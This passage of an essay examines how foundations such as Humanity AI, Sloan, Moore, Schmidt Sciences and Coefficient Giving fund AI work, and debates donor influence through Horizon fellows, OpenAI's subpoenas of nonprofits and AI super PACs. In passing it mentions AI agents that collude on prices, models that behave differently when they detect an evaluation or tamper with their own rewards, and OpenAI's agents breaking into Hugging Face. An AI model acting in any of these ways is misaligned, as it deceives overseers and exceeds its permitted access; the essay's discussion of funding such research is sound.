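Someone who accepts Holden Karnofsky's argument for Open Philanthropy's AI work will object that Humanity AI leaves out the worst possible outcome. Concern for people with little power does not justify this omission, because poor people would probably suffer most in an engineered pandemic and nobody could organise to protect them afterwards.

The foundations' better reply is that other donors already fund this work. Coefficient Giving alone commits hundreds of millions of dollars a year to it. Another $10 million would add little to that, but it is more than Humanity AI's pooled fund has given to all its named grantees combined. Ford and Mellon also know far more about labour groups and museums than about how to control an AI system. By Open Philanthropy's own test of neglectedness, they may do more good by staying in their current fields.

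That reply depends on a division of labour, which is inconsistent with some advocates' further claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Also, if groups that work on present harms write a law without considering more dangerous systems, the institutions it creates may be of little use against those systems. The foundations could reduce this risk cheaply by paying a few grantees to check whether proposed rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports would also work for the most capable models. AI Now's national security grant may fund some of this work, but the other announced grants show little sign of it.

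Critics are partly right that Humanity AI spreads its money thinly. A $500,000 grant would cover about two years' pay for the initiative's executive director, at the middle of the advertised salary range. Ten equal grants also look like a compromise among funders with different interests, since a committee with a firm view of what mattered most would probably have given some groups more. In the open call, applicants explain what their projects need, so those grants should vary more in size.

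But small grants are normal in this field. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants averaged less than $800,000 in 2025. Several of Humanity AI's grantees also receive money from individual members, so the pooled grant understates their support. AI Now and Data & Society each have $2.5 million from MacArthur and the pooled fund combined. The money is spread thin more by the range of subjects than by the size of the grants. Funding for foreign policy analysis, collective memory and college guidance may all be well spent, but success in one area does little for the others, although the funders describe the grants as "mutually reinforcing".

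The most serious weakness is that Humanity AI has not said what result would count as failure. Its funders want people to have more "agency" and "voice", and a grantee can nearly always claim progress by reporting that more people attended a meeting. *Gender Shades* shows that work on present harms can meet a higher standard, because it measured an error rate that others could see fall. A project on workplace surveillance could record how many employers changed their rules and whether workers were still better off a year later.

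AI Civics would be a good place to try this, since researchers have little systematic evidence on what AI programmes in public libraries achieve. Data & Society could start the course in some library systems, chosen at random, a year before others. It could then compare the two groups on whether residents knew which local body made a decision about AI, whether more of them took part, and whether any contract or policy changed as a result. Some decisions would take longer than a year. A community might also reasonably choose to keep a system that Data & Society dislikes, and the study should count that as a success too if residents understood the choice and had a real chance to refuse.

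## Sloan, Moore and Schmidt Sciences: the case for funding science and public understanding

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation pays for research on whether life could survive in the clouds of Venus, on electricity markets and on the teaching of introductory science. AI comes up in several of its programmes, but none exists to reduce AI's dangers, and Sloan doesn't campaign for any view of them. According to its *2025 Highlights*, the foundation had about $2.3 billion in assets that year and awarded $88.8 million in grants across its four main areas.

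Sloan's best-documented work close to AI is a data science programme it ran with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, set up by the Intel co-founder and his wife. Schmidt Sciences also funds science in general, but goes further by funding research on AI safety.

### Why a science funder might stay out of the argument

People who disagree about AI mostly need the same facts. A senator who wants to license AI developers and one who thinks licences would only protect big companies both need to know how often AI systems fail and whether anyone can reproduce the results that companies announce. Research on these questions is useful whichever senator is right, whereas a campaign for licences does harm if licences turn out to be a mistake.

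Staying out of the campaign also makes the research a foundation funds more believable. If FLI paid for a study that found a new model dangerous, readers who oppose regulation would suspect the result because FLI already wanted a prohibition. They would have less reason to suspect the same study if a foundation that also funds astronomy had paid for it. A foundation might lose this advantage by running a single advertising campaign.

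Universities also have problems that companies have little reason to solve. They promote people mainly for publishing papers, so a scientist who spends two years writing software for hundreds of colleagues may damage her career. A foundation can pay a university to try a new kind of job. If it works, the university may keep the job after the grant ends.

Sloan's public-understanding work follows similar reasoning. Voters will hear about AI from companies that sell it and from groups that want to restrict it. Voters who know roughly how AI systems learn and where they go wrong can judge the claims of both.

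All of this depends on there being time for research to settle the important questions, which FLI and Coefficient doubt. Moore and Sloan's attempt to reform university data science gives some idea of how much this kind of funding achieves and how long it takes.

### The Data Science Environments

Data science uses statistics and computing, including machine learning, to draw conclusions from large amounts of data. In the early 2010s, telescopes, gene sequencers and seafloor sensors were producing data faster than scientists could analyse it. An astronomer might need a method that a statistician across campus already knew, but the two had little reason to meet. People who could turn the method into working software often had short contracts and no prospect of a professorship.

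The Sloan Foundation describes the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments as a five-year, $37.8 million initiative that it launched with the Moore Foundation in 2013. The two foundations wanted to bring data scientists together with researchers in other disciplines, create lasting university careers for data scientists, and develop better tools and research practices. The programme was part of Moore's wider Data-Driven Discovery Initiative.

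The foundations chose universities more for their commitment than for their existing expertise. According to Katz's *Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments* (2019), they wrote to the vice presidents for research at 15 universities. Advisers narrowed the field to six, and foundation staff met people at all six before choosing Berkeley, New York University (NYU) and the University of Washington. Each received about $12.5 million.

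Faculty from the three universities met for two days to design the programme. Each university then ran an institute outside its departments, with shared space where people from different fields could meet. Working groups took on problems such as careers, education, software and reproducibility (whether other scientists can repeat an analysis and get the same result).

Washington's Incubator is a good example of what the institutes did. A researcher with a data problem applied for help, and if the institute accepted her project, she spent at least 16 hours a week in its studio working beside a data scientist. He advised her but didn't do the work for her, so that she could use the method herself when she returned to her laboratory.

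NYU tried to copy the Incubator and found that it took too much staff time. It offered seed grants of up to $25,000 instead, then dropped those too, partly because most faculty had fairly basic computing needs that master's students could meet. The foundations had expected false starts and let the universities change course.

The three institutes began from different positions, as the table shows. Its figures come from Katz, with the yearly counts of papers added together.

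| | Berkeley | NYU | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | No institute | A centre that mainly ran a master's programme | An institute founded in 2008 |
| Participants in 2015 and 2017 | 31, then 66 | 33, then 59 | 88, then 96 |
| Professors among them | 8, then 24 | 17, then 27 | 33, then 24 |
| Papers, 2015–17 | 315 | 365 | 467 |
| Future funding, as of May 2018 | Still looking for it | Probably enough from tuition and the university, but a new director might change the plans | About $1.75m a year from the university and the state |

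### What the evaluators found

In 2015 the foundations hired the research firm Abt Associates to evaluate the programme. Luba Katz's team visited each university once a year for three years and conducted 132 individual and group interviews. They also attended the programme's annual meetings, read its progress reports and spoke to the leaders of 17 similar centres elsewhere. A survey of people who had taken part in the institutes' internal programmes drew 64 responses: 20 from Washington's Incubator, 36 from its summer programme on social problems, and eight from NYU's seed grants. Berkeley's staff gave an interview instead of taking the survey.

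Katz concluded that the programme was meeting its goals. Over three years, the institutes reported about 1,200 papers and more than 200 software products, nearly all of them publicly available. Half of the Incubator respondents and 31% of the summer programme respondents had continued collaborations they began in those programmes. About half of the nine Washington faculty members the team interviewed had changed the direction of their research because of the institute.

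The most lasting effects may be on teaching. Berkeley's institute helped develop Data 8, an introductory course that other universities adopted. Many people at Berkeley, including its leaders, also credited the institute with prompting a new Division of Data Science, one of the university's largest reorganisations in more than a decade. A foundation can't reorganise a university, but it can support people there who want to. Several departments at the University of Washington also added data science options to their degrees.

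The value of the software is harder to judge. Katz could not measure how widely people used most of the 234 tools on her list, and only 39 met her criteria for a closer look, such as frequent citations or good documentation. Astropy, a successful software library for astronomers, began before the grant. But Berkeley's staff helped maintain scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and NumPy, which many other scientific programs depend on. Universities seldom reward this work, although much research would stop without it.

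Counts of participants can be misleading too. The number of professors on Berkeley's list tripled in two years, but junior researchers told Katz that they rarely saw the professors. One guessed that about 15% of the senior people named on the website visited regularly. The professors blamed a lack of time. NYU gave its faculty offices in the building, where people could find them on most days.

The evaluation's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The foundations picked universities that were already keen on data science, at a time when many others were also building it up. The 17 other centres used much the same elements without a Moore-Sloan grant, and about half of them employed data scientists. Some had consulted Berkeley, NYU or Washington, so the programme may have influenced them too. Still, their example suggests that the three winners would have done some of this work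 anyway.

Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the institutes. Many of them gave several interviews, so the 132 interviews represent far fewer people. The institutes' leaders saw a draft of the report, and Abt made most of the changes that they and the other centres' leaders suggested. But the final version still describes failures openly, especially at Berkeley, which makes its praise more credible. The report is good evidence that people met, learned new methods and valued their jobs, but it doesn't show how much less science the universities would have produced without the $37.8 million.

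### Careers and money after the grant

The foundations made less progress on careers. *Career Paths and Prospects in Academic Data Science* (Geiger, Mazel-Cabasse and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 2016 survey of people connected with the three institutes, which had 167 respondents (Law, 2020, *New report on career paths and prospects in US academic data science*). Universities often valued data scientists in junior and supporting roles but lacked long-term careers for them. Respondents also had different ambitions, so a single new job title would not have suited them all. The survey did not include people who had already left universities for companies, and their answers might have been more negative.

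Results varied with the type of job. NYU's fellows had nearly as much independence as assistant professors and few duties besides research. Katz found that all but one of NYU's fellows and postdocs who looked for work won faculty positions, and the other became a data scientist in industry. But some of Berkeley's postdocs had to play down their time at the institute when they applied to traditional departments.

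Data scientists who wanted to stay at a university without becoming professors faced more uncertainty. The University of Washington paid them more than academics usually earn and let them apply for grants in their own names, but some still couldn't see a path to promotion. In the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments' *Creating Institutional Change in Data Science*, written about three years into the programme, the universities admitted that they had "a much better picture of the needs than of the solutions". Sloan was still studying the problem in October 2019, when Katz (2019) reported to it in *Careers of Data Scientists* on the duties, challenges and aspirations of 28 data scientists at 13 institutions.

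As the grant neared its end in May 2018, only Washington had secured long-term funding. Its $1.75 million a year could pay for most of its staff and programmes, but only about $750,000 of that was new, because the state legislature had given the institute $1 million a year since before Moore and Sloan began funding it. Winning the Moore and Sloan grant had also helped the institute obtain $9.3 million from the Washington Research Foundation.

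Berkeley's institute, which had started from nothing, was still looking for money and a clear purpose. It was due to join the new division, but nobody knew whether the division would pay for it. The grant's most secure result therefore came where an institute already existed. Coefficient should note this, since it is now helping to found AI safety organisations without an existing institute to build on.

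Sloan has since closed the programme area that paid for this work, but it still tries to address part of the same problem by funding university offices that help open-source software developers. This includes planning for an office across the University of Texas system.

Changing a university was slow even with money and willing leaders. The foundations sent their first letters in November 2012, and Berkeley's institute was still working out its role in 2018. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years can reasonably object that a new career path would come too late. Moore and Sloan's defenders can reply that a crisis requires experts who trained years earlier. That is a good reason to have started in 2013, but it helps little with a danger that may arrive before the next group of students graduates.

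### AI in Sloan's other research grants

Several of the Sloan Foundation's AI grants concern how AI affects science. A grant to Northeastern University funds two summer programmes, one of them on AI and data ethics, to train early-career philosophers and social scientists who study the use of AI in research. Another grant funds Purdue University to examine how different disciplines adopt AI. It covers two workshops and a case study of formal mathematics, in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

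These are sensible subjects for a science funder. If researchers rely on an AI system that makes plausible-looking mistakes, errors could enter published work faster than reviewers can find them. Mathematics is a useful test case because a proof checker can catch many errors that would go unnoticed in a field like history.

None of these grants is aimed at catastrophic risk, and neither were the Data Science Environments, which were meant to speed up discovery. None of Sloan's current programmes is devoted to the subject, although there may be an exception among the more than 3,600 grants listed on its website. Its completed programmes, however, include one on biosecurity.

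### Films, books and YouTube

Sloan also pays writers and artists to tell stories about science. The Independent Media Initiative, a Sloan grantee, reports in *About the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation* that over two decades the foundation has supported more than 850 narrative film projects, 100 documentaries, 200 books and 350 theatre productions. Sloan's film grants share a commitment to accuracy and scientific rigour, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Artistic Expression Meets Scientific Inquiry* (2018).

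Sloan often supports a project before anyone else has agreed to make it. In *Program Updates*, the programme's director, Weber (2025), describes a session at the Toronto film festival where four screenwriters pitched scripts about science to producers. Sloan also offers a $100,000 prize for a documentary on YouTube or TikTok and $50,000 for a short fiction film or pilot, with scientists and video makers on the jury. The foundation reports giving $890,667 in 2025 to fund three years of a website about science and film and a set of student screenwriting prizes.

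AI is one of many themes in Sloan's public understanding work. The 2025 books Weber lists include ones on seals, breadfruit and whale song, and a history of online copyright that continues into the age of AI. Sloan has also given Metropole Film Board a grant to develop *Beyond the Algorithm: Hope, Hype, and Humanity in the Age of AI*, a five-part, five-hour television-style series. *Love Me*, which won Sloan's feature film prize at the 2024 Sundance festival, is set after humanity has gone extinct, but Weber's March 2025 *Program Updates* describes it as a love story between a buoy and a satellite that explores the limits of AI.

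FLI also pays creators, but as part of a campaign for regulation, so its videos fail if they don't make anyone more worried about AI. Sloan asks for sound science and a good story without requiring viewers to support a cause, and its films fail if they get the science wrong. Sloan can probably reach people who would avoid a film about AI danger, but a love story between two machines may not help them much when they have to judge an AI bill.

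Even an accurate film can favor some concerns over others. Sloan gave a 2020 grant to *Coded Bias*, a documentary about Joy Buolamwini and the errors she found in facial recognition, according to Sloan Film Summit's page on the film. Sloan has also funded her campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League. An accurate film about her could leave its audience more worried about biased software than about losing control of AI. An equally accurate film about AI systems that tamper with their own rewards might have the opposite effect.

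### Safety research as ordinary science

Schmidt Sciences does fund AI safety research. By an outside count, its AI safety science programme has made 27 grants totalling $10 million, an average of about $370,000. That average is nearly twice the average grant in FLI's 2015 research programme and about half the average from Coefficient's technical safety team in 2025.

Researchers can find this work worthwhile without expecting human extinction. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 funding call with Google DeepMind is about safety when AI systems interact. AI agents that trade with one another might collude on prices or spread one another's mistakes. A bank would want to know about that just as much as someone who fears that AI will escape human control.

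Estimates of the chance of extinction are speculative, but researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. This weakens the excuse other science funders might give for staying away, that catastrophic risk is too speculative. Schmidt Sciences can pay for these experiments without telling anyone to support a ban.

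The programme is still small. Coefficient's technical safety team gave more than 15 times as much in 2025, so Schmidt Sciences is unlikely to change the field's overall direction. But it gives researchers who dislike Coefficient's priorities, or whose colleagues distrust effective altruism, another place to apply.

### How neutral is a science funder?

Sloan counts impartiality among its values. That is reasonable if it means that Sloan doesn't tell grantees what to find. The Purdue team should be equally free to conclude that AI is damaging mathematics or improving it. But Sloan still had to decide that AI's effect on mathematics deserved a grant, and the money for that grant could not also pay for research on AI-assisted weapons. Evidence can inform such a choice, but the choice also depends on what the foundation thinks is important.

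Stacie Bloom, who became Sloan's president in January 2026, writes in the foundation's annual highlights that AI tools raise "hard questions about transparency, equity, labor, energy, and credit". Most of these would fit into Humanity AI's programme. Her list omits misuse by terrorists and loss of control, though some of those omissions are natural because she was writing about AI in research. Still, together with *Coded Bias* and the support for Buolamwini's league, the list suggests that Sloan leans towards present harms. Sloan has less need than Ford to defend this preference because it presents itself as a supporter of science in general.

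Funding the Data Science Environments also involved a value judgement. They trained people in machine learning and helped maintain software that AI developers can use. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would see this as a harm, though surely a tiny one compared with the effect of companies' spending. Moore and Sloan thought faster discovery was good for the world. Most people would agree, but the foundations were taking a side on whether the technology should advance.

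Outside reviewers solve only part of the problem. They can stop Sloan's staff from funding weak work on a favourite subject. But they mostly come from established fields, and may find it easier to judge a proposal on telescopes than one on a danger that has never occurred. They also see only the proposals Sloan receives, and a researcher who reads Sloan's list of programmes will not expect the foundation to fund work on AI takeover.

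Sloan could make its impartiality more convincing by funding research on the points that divide people over AI. It could ask a team of sceptics and worried researchers to agree on which experimental results would change their minds about loss of control, and then to run the experiments. Such a grant would not commit Sloan to any view of the risk. If it were the size of an average Schmidt Sciences award, it would cost less than 0.5 per cent of what Sloan gave away in 2025.

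## The case against letting private donors set the agenda

All of these foundations, from FLI to Sloan, decide which questions about AI deserve money, and no voter can overrule them. Scholars, journalists and politicians object to this for very different reasons, but most of their objections share an argument:

1. A few fortunes supply most of the money for work on AI risk.
2. The people who receive the money adapt to the donors' wishes.
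3. The public cannot remove the donors.
4. Public debate about AI therefore comes to reflect the donors' views.

The conclusion also depends on nobody else having enough public influence to outweigh the donors. A donor could pay for nearly all the research on a subject and still have little effect on what voters and legislators think about it.

### How few fortunes

Most of the AI safety grant money that Manifund counted in 2025 came through Coefficient Giving, mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Forbes India, the couple have given away more than $4 billion and still have about $11 billion personally and roughly $10 billion in their foundation. The remaining money could fund AI grants at $1 billion a year for two decades if they funded nothing else.

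Recipients also run a risk by depending on so few donors. Campos and Schiff cite Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose fortune collapsed in 2022, and suggest that a broader base of supporters would make the field more resilient.

The claim is weaker for AI philanthropy as a whole. Humanity AI alone has ten funders, and Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes technology donors with quite different interests. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund disease research that uses AI, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to universities. But these technology donors made their money in the same industry, and someone whose concerns they don't share has to turn to older fortunes such as Ford's or Mellon's.

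### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-known evidence that recipients adapt to their donors comes from *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis's study of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) in the 1920s and early 1930s. The NAACP had made its name by fighting lynching and mob violence, but it was short of money. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation that a young heir had set up in 1922, offered support, though its directors cared more about labour and education than about racial violence. Francis argues that the NAACP's leaders gradually moved their programme towards a legal campaign against unequal schools, which the fund was willing to pay for.

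Francis calls this "movement capture". It can happen without anyone giving an order. A group proposes what it thinks the funder will accept, hires people for the work that is funded, and becomes known for that work. After a few years, its original aim has fewer staff and gets less attention.

Some details of the NAACP's story fit the thesis less well. The schools campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP in the 1920s, also sat on the Garland Fund's board. The NAACP had its own reasons to prefer the courts after southern senators blocked an anti-lynching bill in 1922, and it still lobbied for such a law in the 1930s. Most of this doesn't answer Francis's complaint, which is about who chose the NAACP's priorities. Black Americans who feared mob violence lost some of their main defender's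 attention, and few of them had any say in that choice.

Many AI safety groups don't fit this pattern because donors helped create them, so they had no earlier agenda to lose. Donors influence such a field mainly by choosing which groups exist. This is harder for outsiders to notice than a change of programme, because they never hear of the groups that failed to start. Capture is a greater danger for organisations with members and a cause of their own, such as the unions and churches that AI campaigners now want as partners. It may also affect university researchers, though they have salaries and job security that the NAACP's staff lacked.

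### What could justify a foundation's power

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich asks why a democracy should tolerate foundations, which turn private wealth into public influence, answer to neither voters nor customers, and may last forever. Taxpayers also subsidise them. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar she gives, a $1 million gift costs the treasury $350,000, but she alone decides what the whole million is for.

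Reich considers two justifications for foundations. One is pluralism, the idea that many donors with different tastes will support things that a majority would neglect. He finds this just partly convincing, because only the wealthy can set up foundations. He thinks the argument from discovery is stronger. Companies avoid experiments that won't make a profit, and politicians avoid those that won't show results before an election. A foundation can wait longer and risk failure. If an experiment works, governments can decide whether to adopt it.

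Some AI philanthropy passes this test easily. Open Philanthropy began funding safety research years before most politicians had heard of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contributed $14 million to a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, an idea that interested him because AI might destroy jobs. According to Observer, about a third of the 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month for three years, and the others received $50. The larger payments gave people more freedom in choosing work and housing but did not solve problems such as chronic illness. Altman has since become less enthusiastic about a universal basic income. Reich hoped donors would do roughly this, funding experiments that could change their minds.

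Advertising is harder to defend this way. FLI already knows what it wants voters to conclude, so *Protect What's Human* is not an experiment in Reich's sense. FLI has to defend it as free speech instead.

The government can hold a foundation to account by taking away its tax exemption. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, members of the Trump administration threatened to do this to liberal funders, and Vice President Vance attacked the Ford Foundation by name, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facing free speech threats, foundations prepare for next volley*. (Ford supports the Chronicle financially.) Few of the foundations' academic critics would welcome accountability of this kind. If officials can punish a foundation for its views, it will probably become too timid to be useful for discovery.

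General rules are safer, but they have gaps. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is not legally a private foundation, so it does not have to pay out a minimum each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The 5% minimum for private foundations would require it to distribute about $6.5 billion a year. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes as its largest outside commitment up to then.

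### The charge of narrowness

Scholars of AI ethics object more to what AI safety donors believe. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) that engineers can't make AI safe by technical means alone, because the harm a system does depends on the people and institutions that use it. They called AI safety a "near-monoculture" and wanted many more disciplines and communities involved.

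Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym covers seven related ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these beliefs drive both the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do almost any mental task, and much of the campaign to make it safe. They also object that nobody can say what a thorough test of such a machine would be, because engineers test a system against a defined purpose and this one is supposed to do everything.

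The historical argument is the weaker half of their case. A claim about AI may be true even if some of its early supporters held repugnant views, and many people who fear loss of control have no connection with these movements. The engineering objection doesn't depend on the history and deserves an answer from anyone who wants to build such a machine. On this point, Gebru is close to FLI, which also opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. But Campos and Schiff report that Gebru and other ethics researchers severely criticised FLI's pause letter for its emphasis on extinction. Since Gebru's own institute began with money from Ford and MacArthur, she seems to object less to private funding than to who provides it and why.

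Campos and Schiff give evidence for and against the charge that the field is a monoculture. Much of the field grew up around one blog, LessWrong, and shares its vocabulary. But its members disagree about whether to pause AI or use it to automate safety research, and about whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. Some think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 dangerously sped up AI, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. This much disagreement about strategy is evidence against a monoculture. Still, all sides accept that catastrophe is the main danger, and a person who doubts that will probably find it harder to get a grant than one who merely dislikes OpenAI.

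### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, turned these worries into a political controversy. It concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government offices and think tanks. Federal law allows nonprofits to pay their salaries. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the institute's first group.

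Politico found that three senators who led on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for two congressional committees and three government departments. Politico also obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, attached a licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, a think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. It replied that the draft wasn't final and that funders don't influence its conclusions.

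Politico inferred from this that the network was pushing Congress towards distant risks and away from present harms, possibly to the benefit of AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Several critics said they feared this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, warned that Congress might take up AI only once. Politico did not, however, identify a clause that a fellow had written, or a bill on discrimination that had failed because of a fellow. The reporting supports the claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for access to important offices, but not the claim that anyone "took over Washington".

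Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the funder's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and denied that it or its grantees were acting for financial gain. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised ideological diversity.

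The offices mostly played down the fellows' importance. Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides supervised his fellow and that the senator made the decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. A senator's staff would be expected to say this, but it is also plausible, since a new arrival on a temporary contract rarely decides what goes into a bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. That rule would probably also bar many fellowships that scientific societies fund. David Skaggs, a former congressman who for years chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure of who backs the fellows. His request is much easier to grant and would let other staff judge the fellows' advice for themselves.

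Horizon has grown since then, and Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes its claim to have helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it. Many effective altruists favour restrictions on chip exports, but so do many others who worry only about China's army, so the bill's contents reveal little about the fellow's influence.

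Horizon says that its many donors hold varied political views. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, of which Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $17.4 million came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't identify the original donors. Horizon, which trains public servants, could settle the question by naming them.

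### The donor-built lobby

Opponents of AI regulation see the same grants as evidence of a lobby. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said on a podcast in May 2025 that job losses and uncontrollable AI were "legitimate things to worry about" but that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, describes his later attacks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning getting the government to write rules that keep out competitors. In August 2026 he mocked a proposed body for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

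Sacks mainly attacks a company in these remarks, though he extended the charge to nonprofits and their donors with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex." Deborah Raji, who worked on the facial recognition audits, has a similar fear and told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. But she wants Congress to deal with bias and privacy in existing products, whereas Sacks wants to spare developers a new regulator. A funder could not satisfy both, since they disagree about whether to add regulation.

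The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tries to prove that there was a plan by tracing connections between effective altruism and the nonprofits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. One of these nonprofits, Encode, receives money from FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That funding is relevant, but some of the other evidence is very weak, such as an organiser's account on an effective altruist forum. The student newspaper also wrongly names Jaan Tallinn, a board member, as FLI's current leader. OpenAI's agents really had broken into Hugging Face, and people who know one another and share donors can organise quickly after such an incident without having planned the crisis.

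### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit structure to a more commercial one, the company used the case to look for hidden donors. Its lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes a man arriving at Johnston's home with the subpoena one evening in August. OpenAI wanted every document he had about its restructuring. Johnston said in an interview that this included what he had discussed with former employees and congressional offices, according to *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats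 and Demands* (Landymore). Encode, which had supported a California AI safety bill, was also subpoenaed. *OpenAI #15* (Zvi) quotes a statement in which Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He denied that OpenAI had opposed the California bill, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The nonprofits denied having ties to competitors. Johnston said he had never taken Musk's money, would have told OpenAI so if asked, and had once written that Musk's own AI company made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Some of OpenAI's suspicions were far-fetched. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy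 groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because one critic lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly owners had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street.

Asking who pays for a campaign is fair, and Musk had been an early donor to FLI. But a list of donors would have answered that question. OpenAI also asked for the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which had much less to do with its funding. Even a subpoena that turns up nothing burdens a one-person organisation. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover his organisation after the publicity.

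Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that in late August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from demanding more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any part Meta had played in it. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. In April 2026 it sent similar questions to Musk's allies at the talent agency WME, according to Jones (2026), in *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama*. OpenAI won the trial against Musk that spring, but the verdict was on Musk's claims and did not settle whether the company had treated the nonprofits fairly.

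The NBC reporter who broke the story held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms and receives money from FLI, one of the groups in the story. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained. NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. Tarbell and Coefficient Giving, another of its funders, both say they never direct coverage. Tani found that fellows had written stories favourable to AI as well as critical ones, but he still thought editors should be wary. A firewall can stop donors from influencing what a reporter writes, but they have already helped decide that the newsroom will have one more reporter on AI rather than on housing.

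OpenAI and Microsoft also fund journalism. They put up $10 million in cash and credits for AI projects at local newspapers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). If donors' money compromises a newsroom, so must money from a company it covers.

### The donors' defence

Besides Reich's argument from discovery, foundations can point out that companies have little reason to look for faults in their own products. Rival foundations also check one another to some extent. Humanity AI's partners fund work on harms that Coefficient leaves aside. People in AI safety also criticise their own side. Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, argued in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, for example, that a pro-regulation group was wrong to pass at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors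 to committees that buy election advertising.

Donors accused of dominating the debate can best answer by pointing to the industry's own spending. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections. Meta planned another $65 million for state races. Public First, which wants stricter rules, hoped to raise $50 million, of which Anthropic pledged $20 million. By early summer, Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million and Public First $13 million, a smaller gap than their plans suggested, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. Even so, a voter who saw an advertisement from one of these two groups probably saw one from Leading the Future.

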